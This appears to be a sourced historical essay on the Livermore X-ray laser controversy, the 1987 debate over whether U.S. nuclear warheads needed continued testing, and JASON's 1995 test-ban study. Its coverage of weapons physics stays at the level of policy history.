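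The reporter Robert Scheer made the dispute public that November. According to *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’*, a Los Angeles Times editorial that followed his article, an internal Livermore review agreed with Los Alamos, but program managers were going ahead with a $30 million test instead of waiting six months to a year for a better instrument. *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the members wanted the instrument fixed first. The Los Angeles Times (1986) later reported that officials acknowledged the scientific disagreement and conducted the test after a short delay. The test, called Goldstone, took place on December 28, 1985. Hecht writes that it showed the beam was dimmer than Livermore had believed, and that efforts to focus the beam also failed.

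### GAO's first review

Two of those members, Edward Markey and Bill Green, also asked GAO to investigate. Its staff worked at the three weapons laboratories and the SDI office and contacted JASON, the group of academic advisers. They gave the congressmen a classified briefing in April 1986 and published a short version in June.

GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) rejected the newspaper's description of the problem as a "design flaw" in the instruments, though GAO said it could not explain why in an unclassified document. GAO also saw no need to have delayed the test. It did confirm that past calculations of the beam's absolute power had been inaccurate.

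The Energy Department had told Congress that it had conveyed the program's status accurately "in all cases" and knew of no major scientific concern that managers had failed to consider fully before a test. GAO declined to give an opinion on these answers because its review was limited and the department's terms were so sweeping, but it said it knew of nothing that would make it question them. This meant only that a limited search had found no contrary evidence, not that GAO endorsed the program. GAO also called the X-ray laser a research program "with many unresolved issues".

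GAO interviewed every reviewer and critic the newspaper had named. None doubted that the device had lased, and they generally supported the program while pointing to problems that managers needed to address. GAO described them as participants or peer reviewers, not outside critics. It also asked about the tests and funding. Woodruff had resigned his post eight months earlier over what Teller and Wood were telling officials, but GAO's public report does not mention this.

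### Woodruff's complaint and the second review

Woodruff filed a grievance in April 1987 with the University of California, which ran Livermore for the government. He wrote that staying in his post had "lent my personal technical credibility" to Teller's and Wood's statements. He also accused Batzel of demoting him after he resigned. The letter became public in October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, a scientists' group largely opposed to SDI had received it anonymously in the mail. Woodruff confirmed it was genuine but called its release "totally inappropriate". When reporters asked which technical claims were false, he said they would never know, because the information was "legitimately classified".

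An assistant to the university's president investigated and called it "a valid difference of opinion". By then the Energy Department had received reports from two investigators: George Dacey, a president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Foster added that Keyworth, Nitze, McFarlane and other officials did not feel misled. In McFarlane's case, this is weak evidence that he was not misled, since he had not received Woodruff's side of the argument. Both investigators came from the weapons laboratories, and Foster had helped found the one under investigation.

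Representative George Brown of California then asked GAO for a second review, which ran from November 1987 to June 1988. The auditors compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what Livermore's "official channel" (its managers and the program's scientists) had told the same officials. They read laboratory records from 1981 through 1987 and interviewed Livermore scientists who knew the program. They used the official channel's statements as their standard but did not verify them or try to decide whether either side was correct.

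This method could show whether Teller had departed from his laboratory's position, but not whether that position was sound. It also made Woodruff's own statements part of the standard for judging his complaint.

GAO found that official statements about the program had been similar to most of those Woodruff attacked. In 1982 and 1983, program leaders had told a White House panel when they expected to reach Excalibur's brightness, and both dates fell within Teller's time frame. So did the date in a 1984 plan by staff from all three weapons laboratories. These dates assumed budgets that the program never received. A few weeks before Wood's CIA briefing, Miller had also described independently aimable beams in wording much like Wood's.

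GAO's comparison was incomplete for Teller's boldest claims. GAO found no official estimate of when Livermore would achieve Super-Excalibur. It did not search the records for statements about one laser destroying the whole Soviet land-based missile force, because that weapon was still only a theory. Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that there were "no data at this stage of the game which would support that", though he told GAO that no data refuted it either.

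In the interviews, Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's letter to Keyworth was accurate. Most of those with an opinion considered his date for Super-Excalibur "conceivable or not impossible", which is a low standard for advice to a national security adviser. Woodruff had also called the desk-sized weapon "not impossible". Most thought Wood's energy figure was technically correct if one used the uncorrected readings and measured the energy at the laser. However, a weapon's effectiveness depends on the energy that reaches the target.

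Representative Pete Stark of California called GAO's report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, GAO refused in 1989, maintaining that Teller's letters had not been unwarranted when he wrote them. It allowed that some of the scientists might since have changed their minds, but said it had accurately reported what they told it. Another item in *National Lab Briefs* said that a congressional committee was looking into allegations that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair. GAO's defense is reasonable but limited, because GAO had recorded what Livermore said and believed, while many readers wanted to know whether those beliefs were justified.

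About a week after the report came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington said at Livermore that scientists should not take opposite sides in public if it would damage the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* quotes him as saying, "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab." He also said, "I put my money on Dr. Teller." Woodruff had first tried to settle the dispute inside the laboratory, where Batzel had twice kept his corrections from going out. Woodruff told the newspaper that he was responsible for giving technical assessments, whoever used them, and that he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him in his new job.

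### Which checks worked, and how the letters avoided them

Measurement by a rival laboratory, Los Alamos, was the check that worked. Los Alamos had a competitor's motive for finding fault, but Livermore's internal reviewers reached the same conclusion, so rivalry alone can't explain the criticism. Livermore did not revise its figures until about a year and a half after Teller's letter to Keyworth, and the Goldstone test confirmed the weaker beam two years after the letter.

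Better measurements corrected the claims about brightness and energy but did not overturn the basic claim of lasing. The Livermore physicist Joseph Nilsen, in *X-ray lasers*, still credits the laboratory with the first X-ray laser, although the technical record remains classified. Some independent support comes from a 1997 article, described by Nilsen, in which Soviet weapons scientists reported producing X-ray lasers with nuclear explosions in 1987. They had started their program partly to find out whether a laser like the one in *Aviation Week* was feasible. Meanwhile, the Energy Department was justifying faster American work by saying it needed to learn what the Soviets might achieve.

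Nobody had tested Super-Excalibur in 1984, so no test results could correct Teller's claims about it. Officials needed the judgment of people who knew the program but were less enthusiastic about it. Outside scientists provided a similar judgment in April 1987, when the American Physical Society published an 18-month study of laser and particle-beam weapons. The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* reports the study's estimate that researchers would need at least a decade just to decide whether such weapons were feasible. Teller had called the X-ray laser ready for engineering more than three years before the study was published.

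Woodruff's judgment was available within six days of that letter, but it reached officials late, or only in conversation, because Livermore treated the two men's letters differently. Livermore regarded Teller as an individual scientist who could write to whomever he liked, even on laboratory stationery. Woodruff was the responsible manager, so his replies touched on the laboratory's official position, and Batzel held that he alone could speak for Livermore. The rule therefore restrained the person accountable for the program but not its most famous advocate. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that having more of Woodruff's views in writing would have made the record more complete.

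Secrecy made the difference matter more. If Teller had published his claims, other physicists could have answered them without Batzel's permission. The recipient of a classified letter had to know that someone at Livermore disagreed before he could ask for a second opinion. By Woodruff's account, Batzel had promised to show him any of Teller's letters that reached Batzel, but failed to do so.

In 1988, at the university's request, Livermore was preparing a written policy to separate official views from personal ones. With such a policy, an official could know whose opinion he was reading, but the policy alone would not ensure that he also saw the opposing view. That July, Teller and Wood went to the White House to describe Wood's newest idea for missile defense to President Reagan and Vice President Bush. Heppenheimer reports in *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab* that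 Livermore's new director, John Nuckolls, went with them.

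## The 1987 dispute over whether warheads needed nuclear tests

By April 1987, the month Woodruff filed his grievance, six members of Congress had asked Roger Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore theorist and another dissenter, review the secret record of warhead problems and tell them whether it proved that the United States had to keep testing. Batzel agreed, but he also asked George Miller, Woodruff's successor, for a separate report. Both reports appeared that October. Kidder's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) concluded that the country could keep its warheads reliable without nuclear tests. The laboratory's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (1987), by Miller, Brown and Alonso, concluded that keeping them reliable in the long run would require tests.

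### A reviewer chosen by Congress

The Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban partly because it would end proof tests of existing warheads. In *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, Owens (1987) described a pending congressional bill to cut off money for tests above one kiloton. A treaty at the time allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons.

The six legislators, among them Les Aspin, Edward Markey and Edward Kennedy, asked whether past problems showed that the country needed nuclear explosions to find or correct faults in warheads. The alternative was to rely on inspection, nonnuclear tests and remanufacture, which means building new copies of an old warhead to its original specifications.

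Kidder and Miller were both already involved in the issue when they wrote. Many of the examples in the debate came from Jack Rosengren, an analyst at a defense contractor. The legislators knew that Kidder had already written a critique of Rosengren's work, so they could probably guess what Kidder would conclude. Miller ran the weapons program that did Livermore's testing.

Batzel called the request unusual but promised Kidder the material and left him free to answer in both classified and unclassified form. He also gave the legislators reasons to discount Kidder's answer, writing that Kidder was a respected physicist but had no recent, direct responsibility for designing weapons and none for judging the reliability of deployed ones. He wrote that Miller and his staff had "the experience base to make the necessary judgements".

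Woodruff had held that kind of responsibility, yet Batzel had discouraged him from sending his corrections to the White House. Kidder had an advantage because Congress had asked for him by name. The legislators reminded Batzel that the House Armed Services Committee had twice said on the record that it did not want to lose access to the laboratories' experts. A written request from Congress let a cleared employee put his disagreement with his director on paper and be sure that the people making the decision would read it.

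### The record both sides used

Los Alamos had put 25 new designs into the stockpile since 1958, and Livermore had put in 16. Miller and colleagues listed 15 of these 41 designs that later needed nuclear tests to identify, assess or fix a problem. They based their statement that a third of all designs had needed such tests on this list. They wrote that testing had first revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases.

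Several cases involved one-point safety. A warhead is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its high explosive at a single spot produces no significant nuclear yield.

| Warheads | Problems listed by Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|
| B28/W49, B43, W44, W45, W50, B57, W59 | Doubts about performance as radioactive materials aged; five also needed better one-point safety |
| W47 | Corrosion, vulnerability to missile defenses, and a safety device that jammed |
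| W52 | A replacement explosive, adopted without a nuclear test, that cut the yield to a fraction |
| W68 | Decomposing explosive; the rebuilt warhead fell short of its predicted yield |
| B61 | A change to a safer explosive, and weaker performance in the cold |
| W79 | A part that proved too hard to make, which led to a later redesign |
| W80 | Failure at low temperature |
| W84 | A production warhead that fell short of its predicted yield |
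| "WXX" | A one-point safety concern in a weapon the authors could not name |

Kidder reviewed 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited. The unnamed weapon, whose problem was recent, may account for the difference. He concluded that the history of the 14 designs had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable. He again based his confidence on several classes of nuclear test from the previous decade, and on the weapons' known strengths and weaknesses, in a later conference paper, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a test ban*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about what the old failures meant for newer warheads.

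### Which old failures mattered

Miller's own case histories help explain Kidder's conclusion. Nine of the 15 troubled designs had entered the stockpile by 1964, and some of their problems came from the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, is the clearest example. It used an explosive that designers had to replace after two accidental explosions killed six people at Los Alamos in 1959. They could not test the change during the moratorium, and they were so confident in it that they did not test it promptly afterward. The Army received the warhead in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally exploded one, its yield was too low to be militarily useful.

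Seven of the nine troubled Los Alamos designs shared one problem, an unexpected sensitivity to radioactive aging. Tests of an aged B43 bomb and an aged W45 each gave about half the expected yield. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the laboratories had solved this problem long before, but because they counted designs, it added seven cases to their total. Their three-quarters figure also depends on it. By their account, testing revealed problems in three of Livermore's six troubled designs, so the figure can be right only if they also credit testing with finding the problems in at least eight of the nine Los Alamos designs, including most of those with the aging problem.

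Miller drew a different lesson from the same episode, noting that a single mistake had affected seven kinds of weapon at once. Modern warheads had explosives, detonators and security features in common, so another shared flaw could affect a large part of the arsenal.

Problems continued after the 1960s. Three of the 11 designs added since 1970 had needed further nuclear tests. One was the W80, the warhead for the air-launched cruise missile. Los Alamos had tested it successfully, and nonnuclear experiments on its primary at low temperature had shown nothing wrong. But in a final nuclear test at low temperature, the primary produced too little energy to ignite the secondary. Designers changed the warhead and a second test succeeded, but in 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure in a calculation from basic physics.

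The W80 case is good evidence that nonnuclear checks can miss a complete failure. It is weaker evidence against a test ban, because the laboratory found the flaw before the warhead entered service, and a ban would have left the corrected version in place. The W79, an artillery shell, also fits the laboratory's argument poorly, because the Army knew when it received the shell that it did not yet meet all the requirements.

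The legislators had asked about copying "thoroughly tested" warheads. Miller and colleagues replied that no warhead had been thoroughly tested. The laboratories usually tested a weapon fewer than ten times in its life, too few to cover every temperature, age and type of attack. Miller and colleagues also answered critics who pointed out how well designers predicted the yield of new devices. They explained that a device has generous margins in its first test, and that designers reduce those margins later, when they make it lighter or add safety features.

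### Two shortfalls without an explanation

The W68 and W84 were the laboratory's best evidence, because both were fairly recent and experienced designers had expected them to work as predicted.

Routine inspection, not a nuclear test, showed that the explosive in the W68, the warhead on the Poseidon submarine missile, was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Livermore could have replaced the explosive with the same material every five years, but chose a more stable one that it had tested during the warhead's original development. Some suppliers had gone out of business, so other materials changed too. A nuclear test of a rebuilt warhead under simulated extreme conditions produced a lower yield than the designers expected. They did not know whether the new explosive, the other changes or both were responsible.

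The W84 was the warhead for the ground-launched cruise missile. Its production version differed in several small ways from the one Livermore had developed, and the designers had judged each change harmless. They then tested a warhead that had been in the field for a year, slightly modified to imitate aging, and its yield was also too low. The known changes, separately or together, could not explain the loss of yield. Only three years had passed between the last yield test of the development version and the test of the production version. Miller and colleagues concluded that something important must have changed in manufacturing and that no one had written the change into the specifications.

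Both warheads stayed in service. Livermore considered the W68's yield acceptable, although it later resisted a Navy request to relax some burdensome maintenance. A second W84 test satisfied the designers that the weapon was not close to failing.

The two cases can therefore support either side. The warheads would have worked, but the cases are much less reassuring about whether Livermore understood the designs well enough to copy them decades later. The W68 is also a poor test of Kidder's proposal, because its builders deliberately replaced the explosive. Miller replied that a fresh batch of the original explosive might have caused the same shortfall, which is possible, but nobody tried it.

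### Skills that nobody wrote down

Miller and colleagues argued that exact copying was impossible. Their main example from outside the laboratories was the Polaris A3 missile, whose rocket motors Lockheed began rebuilding for Britain in 1982. Insulation from a new supplier met the original specification, but in a full-scale firing it wore away faster than the old material had, so Lockheed had to make it thicker. Engineers who worked on the rebuild said they would never have succeeded without full-scale tests.

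Yet Miller's position on the near future was close to Kidder's. Most stockpile problems had not needed a nuclear test. Designers with test experience could remanufacture a warhead and be confident that it would work about as well as the original. Miller expected trouble when those designers left. He thought their skills might begin to fade within three to five years, citing the earlier moratorium and Woodruff's 1985 testimony to Congress. That moratorium lasted only about three years, so it provided evidence of people leaving but not of longer-term effects.

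Sociologists call skill of this kind tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people cannot fully express in words, equations or diagrams. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They suggested that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense become "uninvented", and anyone starting again would partly have to reinvent them.

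They summarized the idea in The Independent with a story about the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

Livermore had seen something similar in production. The first W68 warheads were very high quality, but when the factory sped up and hired new assemblers, quality fell so far that production had to stop. Experienced engineers then taught the newcomers how the warhead worked as well as how to put it together.

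Tacit knowledge makes Miller's worry about retiring designers more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of their skill a factory needs to copy a proven weapon. It also makes the laboratory's case hard for anyone else to check. Miller and colleagues wrote that the adequacy of the programs for finding and fixing problems was a matter for "those few experts who are directly responsible for weapon certification". By that standard, neither Congress nor Kidder could have overruled the laboratory, even though the laboratory had an interest in continuing to test.

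One outside group did support the laboratory. The University of California, which ran both design laboratories, had asked its scientific advisory committee to study nuclear testing. The members, who included Livermore's first director, Herbert York, read classified material and spent many days with designers. They agreed that confidence in the stockpile could not have stayed as high without nuclear tests. They also found that the laboratories could design hardier, though somewhat heavier, larger and lower-yield, warheads if the military gave endurance a high priority, so the need for testing came partly from what the military had asked for.

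### What an uncleared reader could learn

Miller and colleagues were the first to publish many of these case histories outside classified documents. Readers without a clearance could then sort the failures by date and cause, find that a single problem accounted for seven designs, and see how much the laboratory conceded about the near future. From this they could tell that "one-third of all designs" was a weaker argument than it sounded.

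The missing information was mostly numerical. The authors did not publish the predicted or measured yields of the W68 and W84, or the minimum that either primary needed to ignite its secondary. A small loss of yield could turn a weapon into a dud if its primary exceeded that minimum by only a thin margin, but would hardly matter if the margin were large. They reported that one unnamed warhead's primary produced 25 percent less energy than expected in the early 1980s, possibly because of the grain size of its explosive, but they did not state its margin. They also dismissed tests below 100 tons as almost useless for maintaining confidence in the stockpile, based on a classified study whose public version, they acknowledged, left out much of the technical reasoning.

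Kidder's dissent was useful even to people who could not judge his physics. Without it, a reader might have assumed that the secret numbers proved the laboratory right. Kidder worked for the same laboratory, had access to classified information and reached the opposite conclusion, so a competent physicist could evidently see the evidence and still disagree. But he was not quite a peer of the designers, and a reader could not tell whether he disagreed because he was less biased or because he knew less.

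### The Drell panel and the price of safer warheads

In February 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told a House panel they were concerned about the safety of some warheads. The House Armed Services Committee set up a three-person advisory panel under the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell. In July Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, wrote to Kennedy that the revelations "underscore the importance of testing".

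Drell's panel reported that December and was particularly concerned about the Trident submarine missiles. As Kidder (1991) explains in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons and Related Nuclear Test Requirements*, up to eight warheads surround the missile's third-stage motor. The motor's propellant can detonate, and the warheads did not use insensitive explosive, which resists fire and impact. On the panel's recommendation, the Navy began loading each missile into its submarine before attaching the warheads. The panel also proposed permanent red teams that could take unresolved safety disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy, a route Woodruff had lacked.

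The panel did not consider how many nuclear tests its safety improvements would require. Kennedy and other members of Congress asked Kidder, who estimated in July 1991 that 10 to 20 tests would be enough to develop safer warheads for the Minuteman and Trident missiles. The panel also wanted to rebuild the bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft with pits that could survive a fuel fire, which would probably take at least one nuclear test for each of five warhead types. Kidder disagreed with this plan. Since 84 percent of accidents with nuclear weapons had involved aircraft, he proposed that the military instead stop flying the weapons in peacetime.

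That September President Bush announced that the military would withdraw many older weapons. Three senators wrote that Kidder's reports had been useful and asked for new figures. In his December 1991 update, Kidder estimated that upgrading all three types of missile warhead would take 11 to 13 tests, or 3 to 4 for the Minuteman alone. Legislators could now weigh a specific safety improvement against the number of tests it required, instead of choosing between testing indefinitely and not testing at all. But Kidder assumed no unexpected difficulties and added only one or two spare tests to each upgrade. Miller could have objected that the W68, W80 and W84 had all had such difficulties.

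Kidder wrote in his 1987 report that remanufactured warheads would deserve confidence without nuclear proof tests. But in the 1991 update, under assumptions meant to keep testing to a minimum, he still allowed one test to verify new production of the unmodified W88. He may have regarded resuming production of a recent warhead, while tests were still legal, as different from maintaining an old stockpile under a test ban. Even so, he apparently saw some value in the kind of check that Miller considered essential.

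### The laboratory's forecast since 1992

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear explosions in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 after a debate partly about whether the country could maintain its weapons without tests. The moratorium that began in 1992 has lasted more than three decades, far longer than the three to five years in which Miller thought designers' judgment might begin to fade.

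So far the stockpile has done better than he predicted. JASON, the academic advisory group, sided with Kidder on the main question in 1995. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the laboratories had major successes over the previous decade in finding and resolving significant problems. It concluded that the country could maintain a safe, secure and reliable stockpile without nuclear explosions.

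Miller was more accurate about people. The same study found notable problems in maintaining the staff and facilities needed for this work, and in 2015 the National Academies also warned about the loss of designers with test experience. Test data also remained useful. When Livermore won the Reliable Replacement Warhead contest in 2007, the American Physical Society noted in a newsletter that Livermore's design was more cautious and, unlike the Los Alamos design, had already been through nuclear tests.

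These years do not fully test Kidder's proposal either, because the government took a different approach. It invested heavily in computer simulation and new experimental facilities so that scientists could assess aging warheads without exploding them. Kidder objected in *Nature* in April 1997. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he thought the government's plans had serious flaws and that it would be better to remanufacture proven weapons when necessary.

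## JASON and the 1995 study for a nuclear test ban

Ray Kidder's 1987 report concluded that warheads could stay reliable without nuclear tests. Livermore's director could discount it because Kidder had no responsibility for judging deployed weapons. In 1995 the Energy Department asked JASON a similar question, and 14 people signed the resulting report. The director's objection would not have worked against them, since four had spent long careers in the weapons laboratories.

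### How JASON works

Senior scientists and government advisers founded JASON in 1960 to bring talented younger people, mostly physicists, into national security work. In *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (1995), Richard Garwin, a physicist who co-wrote JASON's 1995 study, described how the group worked. It then had about 50 members, overseen by a committee they chose from among themselves. They met in Washington for two or three days each spring and fall and did most of their work in a summer session of six or seven weeks, which suited members who taught. An agency would pose a problem, supply background material that was often classified, and brief the members. A typical summer produced about ten substantial reports.

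Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) described JASON's members as tenured professors from major research universities. Tenured professors keep their university jobs even if they displease a sponsor. JASON chooses its own members. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued in *JASON Abides* (2020) that this prevents an administration from packing the group with political allies, as it said the Trump administration had recently done with another Pentagon board. However, members may keep choosing people who share their outlook.

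JASON members can hold very high clearances. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), a copy of a government notice, mentions top secret intelligence and special access programs, which have extra restrictions. David Wright worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that uses JASON's unclassified summaries to criticize weapons programs. His *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call* (2019) said members had full access to relevant classified information. But members still depend on their sponsor to tell them what is relevant.

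Garwin estimated in 1995 that about half of JASON's reports were unclassified. FAS wrote in 2020 that most were classified or otherwise restricted. Both may be right, because an agency can withhold an unclassified report. In *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019), Steven Aftergood wrote that the Agriculture Department had refused to release an unclassified JASON report on estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. In *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (2019), he reported that a Pentagon research agency had withheld another, called "Counterspace", partly for the same reason.

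JASON's record during the Vietnam War was mixed. *Jason and the Bureaucrats*, by POGO, a group that investigates government waste, quotes a longtime defense analyst who recalled that talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after a JASON report on the subject. JASON also encouraged the Pentagon to build an "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, which one member later called extraordinarily naive.

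### The question and the people who answered it

Governments were negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1995 but disagreed on what "comprehensive" meant. Garwin writes that some nuclear powers interpreted it to allow explosions equal to about 2 kilograms of high explosive, and perhaps 100 tons. In Washington, some officials and members of Congress wanted to continue tests of several hundred tons or more to maintain confidence in American warheads. The Energy Department asked JASON for a classified study of how much testing at each yield would contribute to that confidence.

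Sidney Drell, the Stanford physicist who had led the 1990 panel on warhead safety, chaired the study and recruited the four laboratory veterans as full authors. Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos had long experience designing primaries. John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos was a major designer of secondaries. Robert Peurifoy, a retired vice president of Sandia, had been responsible for the nonnuclear parts of stockpile weapons, including the systems that arm and fire them.

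This mix gave the study the advantages of both peer review and outside advice. The professors had less stake in continued testing than a weapons program did, but alone they would have needed the laboratories to explain which problems mattered. Sack and Richter each knew how a different laboratory designed its primaries, and they could recognize an incomplete explanation. Their signatures also made it hard for the laboratories to say that the group did not understand weapons.

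Some of the authors, however, had already made up their minds on the subject. Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb test, but since 1978 he had advised the government that it could keep making warheads as it had in the past. In November 1994 he and Kidder had gone to Paris to discuss with French officials whether France needed to test. Drell and Peurifoy had published an article together on the technical issues of a test ban. Because Drell chose the veterans, outsiders could not know whether four other designers would have signed.

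### What each size of test could show

Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, examined every weapon type the government planned to keep. For each, they reviewed how the laboratories had developed, tested and certified it, looked for signs of aging, and assessed its margin.

The JASON panel assumed that the United States would keep a credible nuclear deterrent, continue to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and follow the policy President Bush had announced in 1992 of developing no new warhead designs.

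On these assumptions, JASON had high confidence in the existing stockpile. It cited more than 1,000 nuclear tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. George Miller's 1987 report for Livermore had stressed that the laboratories usually tested a weapon fewer than ten times. Both can be true because the 150 tests covered many designs. The value of those tests as evidence depends partly on how much a test of one warhead shows about another.

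The JASON study also reviewed past problems that had needed nuclear tests, a subject Kidder and Miller had argued about. For the weapons due to stay in service, it attributed them mainly to "incomplete or inadequate design activities", due in part to the limited knowledge and computers of a decade or more earlier. JASON was persuaded that the laboratories had corrected these problems. This was close to Kidder's view. The public summary names no warheads, so a reader can't tell whether the explanation was meant to cover a case like the W84, whose low yield Livermore had been unable to explain.

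The study then considered what tests of different sizes could add.

| Yield | What a test could show | The authors' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT | Whether a warhead is safe if its explosive goes off at one point | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting | "Partial and possibly misleading" |
| Up to about 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Some value, if tests continue indefinitely |
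| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a repaired primary gives its full yield and ignites the secondary | Possibly necessary after a very serious failure |

Tests with a nuclear yield below the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT are called hydronuclear tests. To keep the yield that low, experimenters have to change the primary drastically, for example by using less explosive or a less reactive pit. The changed device no longer implodes like the real one, so testing it is a poor way to assess a small loss of margin in the weapon itself. Garwin writes that Los Alamos carried out 35 such tests during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and Livermore about 20. They were useful then because computers could not yet do the three-dimensional calculations needed to determine whether a new design was one-point safe. By 1995 the laboratories had better computer methods and could check them against a large record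 of real tests.

A 100-ton test releases at least 50,000 times as much energy but still stops before boosting, the step designers most needed to see.

### Why 500-ton tests would have to continue

The main argument the study group heard for low-yield testing concerned tests with yields of about 500 tons. At that yield, the boost gas ignites and begins to burn. Theory and several past cases suggested that designers could use this early burn to estimate, with some confidence, the yield of an identical primary with full boosting. If a factory had to rebuild a primary because of age, a 500-ton test would help show that the rebuilt version worked.

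But the method works only for an identical primary. If the laboratories tested a warhead in 1998 and a factory rebuilt it in 2015 with material from a new supplier, the 1998 test could not show whether the new material had reduced the yield. The laboratories would have to test the 2015 version and any later ones. A few years of tests before a ban would improve the theory of boosting and the computer codes, but would not directly show that warheads made later were reliable.

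The United States would therefore have to keep testing for as long as it kept rebuilding warheads. The JASON study pointed out that allowing this would turn the comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty like the existing one, with a limit of 500 tons instead of 150 kilotons.

Livermore had used similar reasoning in 1987 to argue for testing. If small, unrecorded changes in manufacturing could reduce a warhead's yield, a short final series of tests would provide little confidence in warheads built later, and the government had to choose between testing indefinitely and finding another source of confidence.

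Garwin also noted in his own paper that nobody had shown the early burn to be a reliable warning sign. If a defect affected the early burn less than the full yield, a bad primary could pass the test. If a defect affected the early burn more, a good primary could fail, and designers might respond with a new design that itself needed a full-yield test. To learn whether the early burn was reliable, the laboratories would first have to explode enough healthy warheads to get statistically valid results.

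The study accepted that continuing 500-ton tests could add to long-term confidence, but it gave higher priority to two other measures. One was a well-funded program to inspect warheads, study how they age, rebuild parts and keep experienced scientists. The other was to increase the margins, for instance by changing the amount of boost gas or replacing it more often. The study also warned the laboratories to resist "improvements" that might make a weapon less reliable.

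JASON's members also acknowledged that small changes to warheads might accumulate over the decades and reduce confidence in them. If a warhead developed a fault serious enough to require a nuclear test, they thought a useful test would have a yield above about 10 kilotons, at least 20 times the proposed limit. They therefore considered a permanent ban acceptable if the treaty let a country withdraw to protect its "supreme national interest".

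President Jacques Chirac had announced that France would conduct a final series of eight tests in the Pacific. Jacques Bouchard, who directed military applications at France's atomic energy agency, wrote that France would need sturdier designs when it rebuilt its warheads after 20 years, and that the tests would qualify those designs. Drell's group, by contrast, thought the United States could increase its warheads' margins without such tests. Both positions may have been sound, because the two countries had different warheads, but the numbers needed to compare them were secret.

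### How the summary became public

By July 16 the authors had agreed on their summary. Over the next few weeks Drell briefed senior civilian and military officials, including the leaders of the three laboratories, who all received copies. The four-page summary contained nothing classified, but it belonged to the Energy Department, which had not formally approved its release.

On the morning of August 4, 1995, a senator read an excerpt from the JASON study on the Senate floor to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. JASON had found no persuasive case for using such tests to detect small changes in margin, and Garwin says the senator quoted the passage out of context. The department gave Senator James Exon the full text, and the summary became public that day.

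The release was possible because JASON had written its conclusions in unclassified form. If they had appeared only in the secret report, other senators could have called the quotation misleading but could not have shown the public why. Roy Woodruff had faced a similar problem in the X-ray laser dispute.

The full text did not persuade most senators. Baker Spring (1995) reports in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a Heritage Foundation paper against the test ban, that the Senate voted 56 to 44 that day to fund the kind of tests a ban would forbid.

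A week later, on August 11, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" treaty that would ban even hydronuclear tests. Wright credits JASON with helping to persuade Clinton to sign the test ban treaty. This is plausible, since Drell had briefed top officials before the announcement. But Clinton already wanted a test ban, and on August 10 France had told the negotiators in Geneva that it favored prohibiting any nuclear explosion. The study probably made a zero limit easier to defend, but the timing alone doesn't show that it changed Clinton's mind.

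### Were the authors independent?

Six months before the study appeared, Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group attacked an earlier JASON report on the Energy Department's plan for maintaining warheads without tests. He wrote his critique, *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995), for Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore. Mello complained that the department had asked whether its program would contribute to science, skills and confidence, questions that almost guaranteed a favorable answer. He said it had not asked which expensive facilities were necessary, what value they offered for their cost, or whether a simpler approach would do.

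Mello also doubted that JASON was independent. Drell worked at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, which received about $180 million a year from the department. Mello did not accuse him of dishonesty, but thought it hard for anyone to be dispassionate when his own institution's funding might be at risk. He added that officials carefully select the classified information they give JASON.

These criticisms apply only partly to the 1995 study. The department's new question could have led to an answer in favor of testing, which some people in the government wanted. The four veterans also knew enough about warheads to notice if officials had left out something important. Mello thought the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests, so he had little reason to dispute the main finding.

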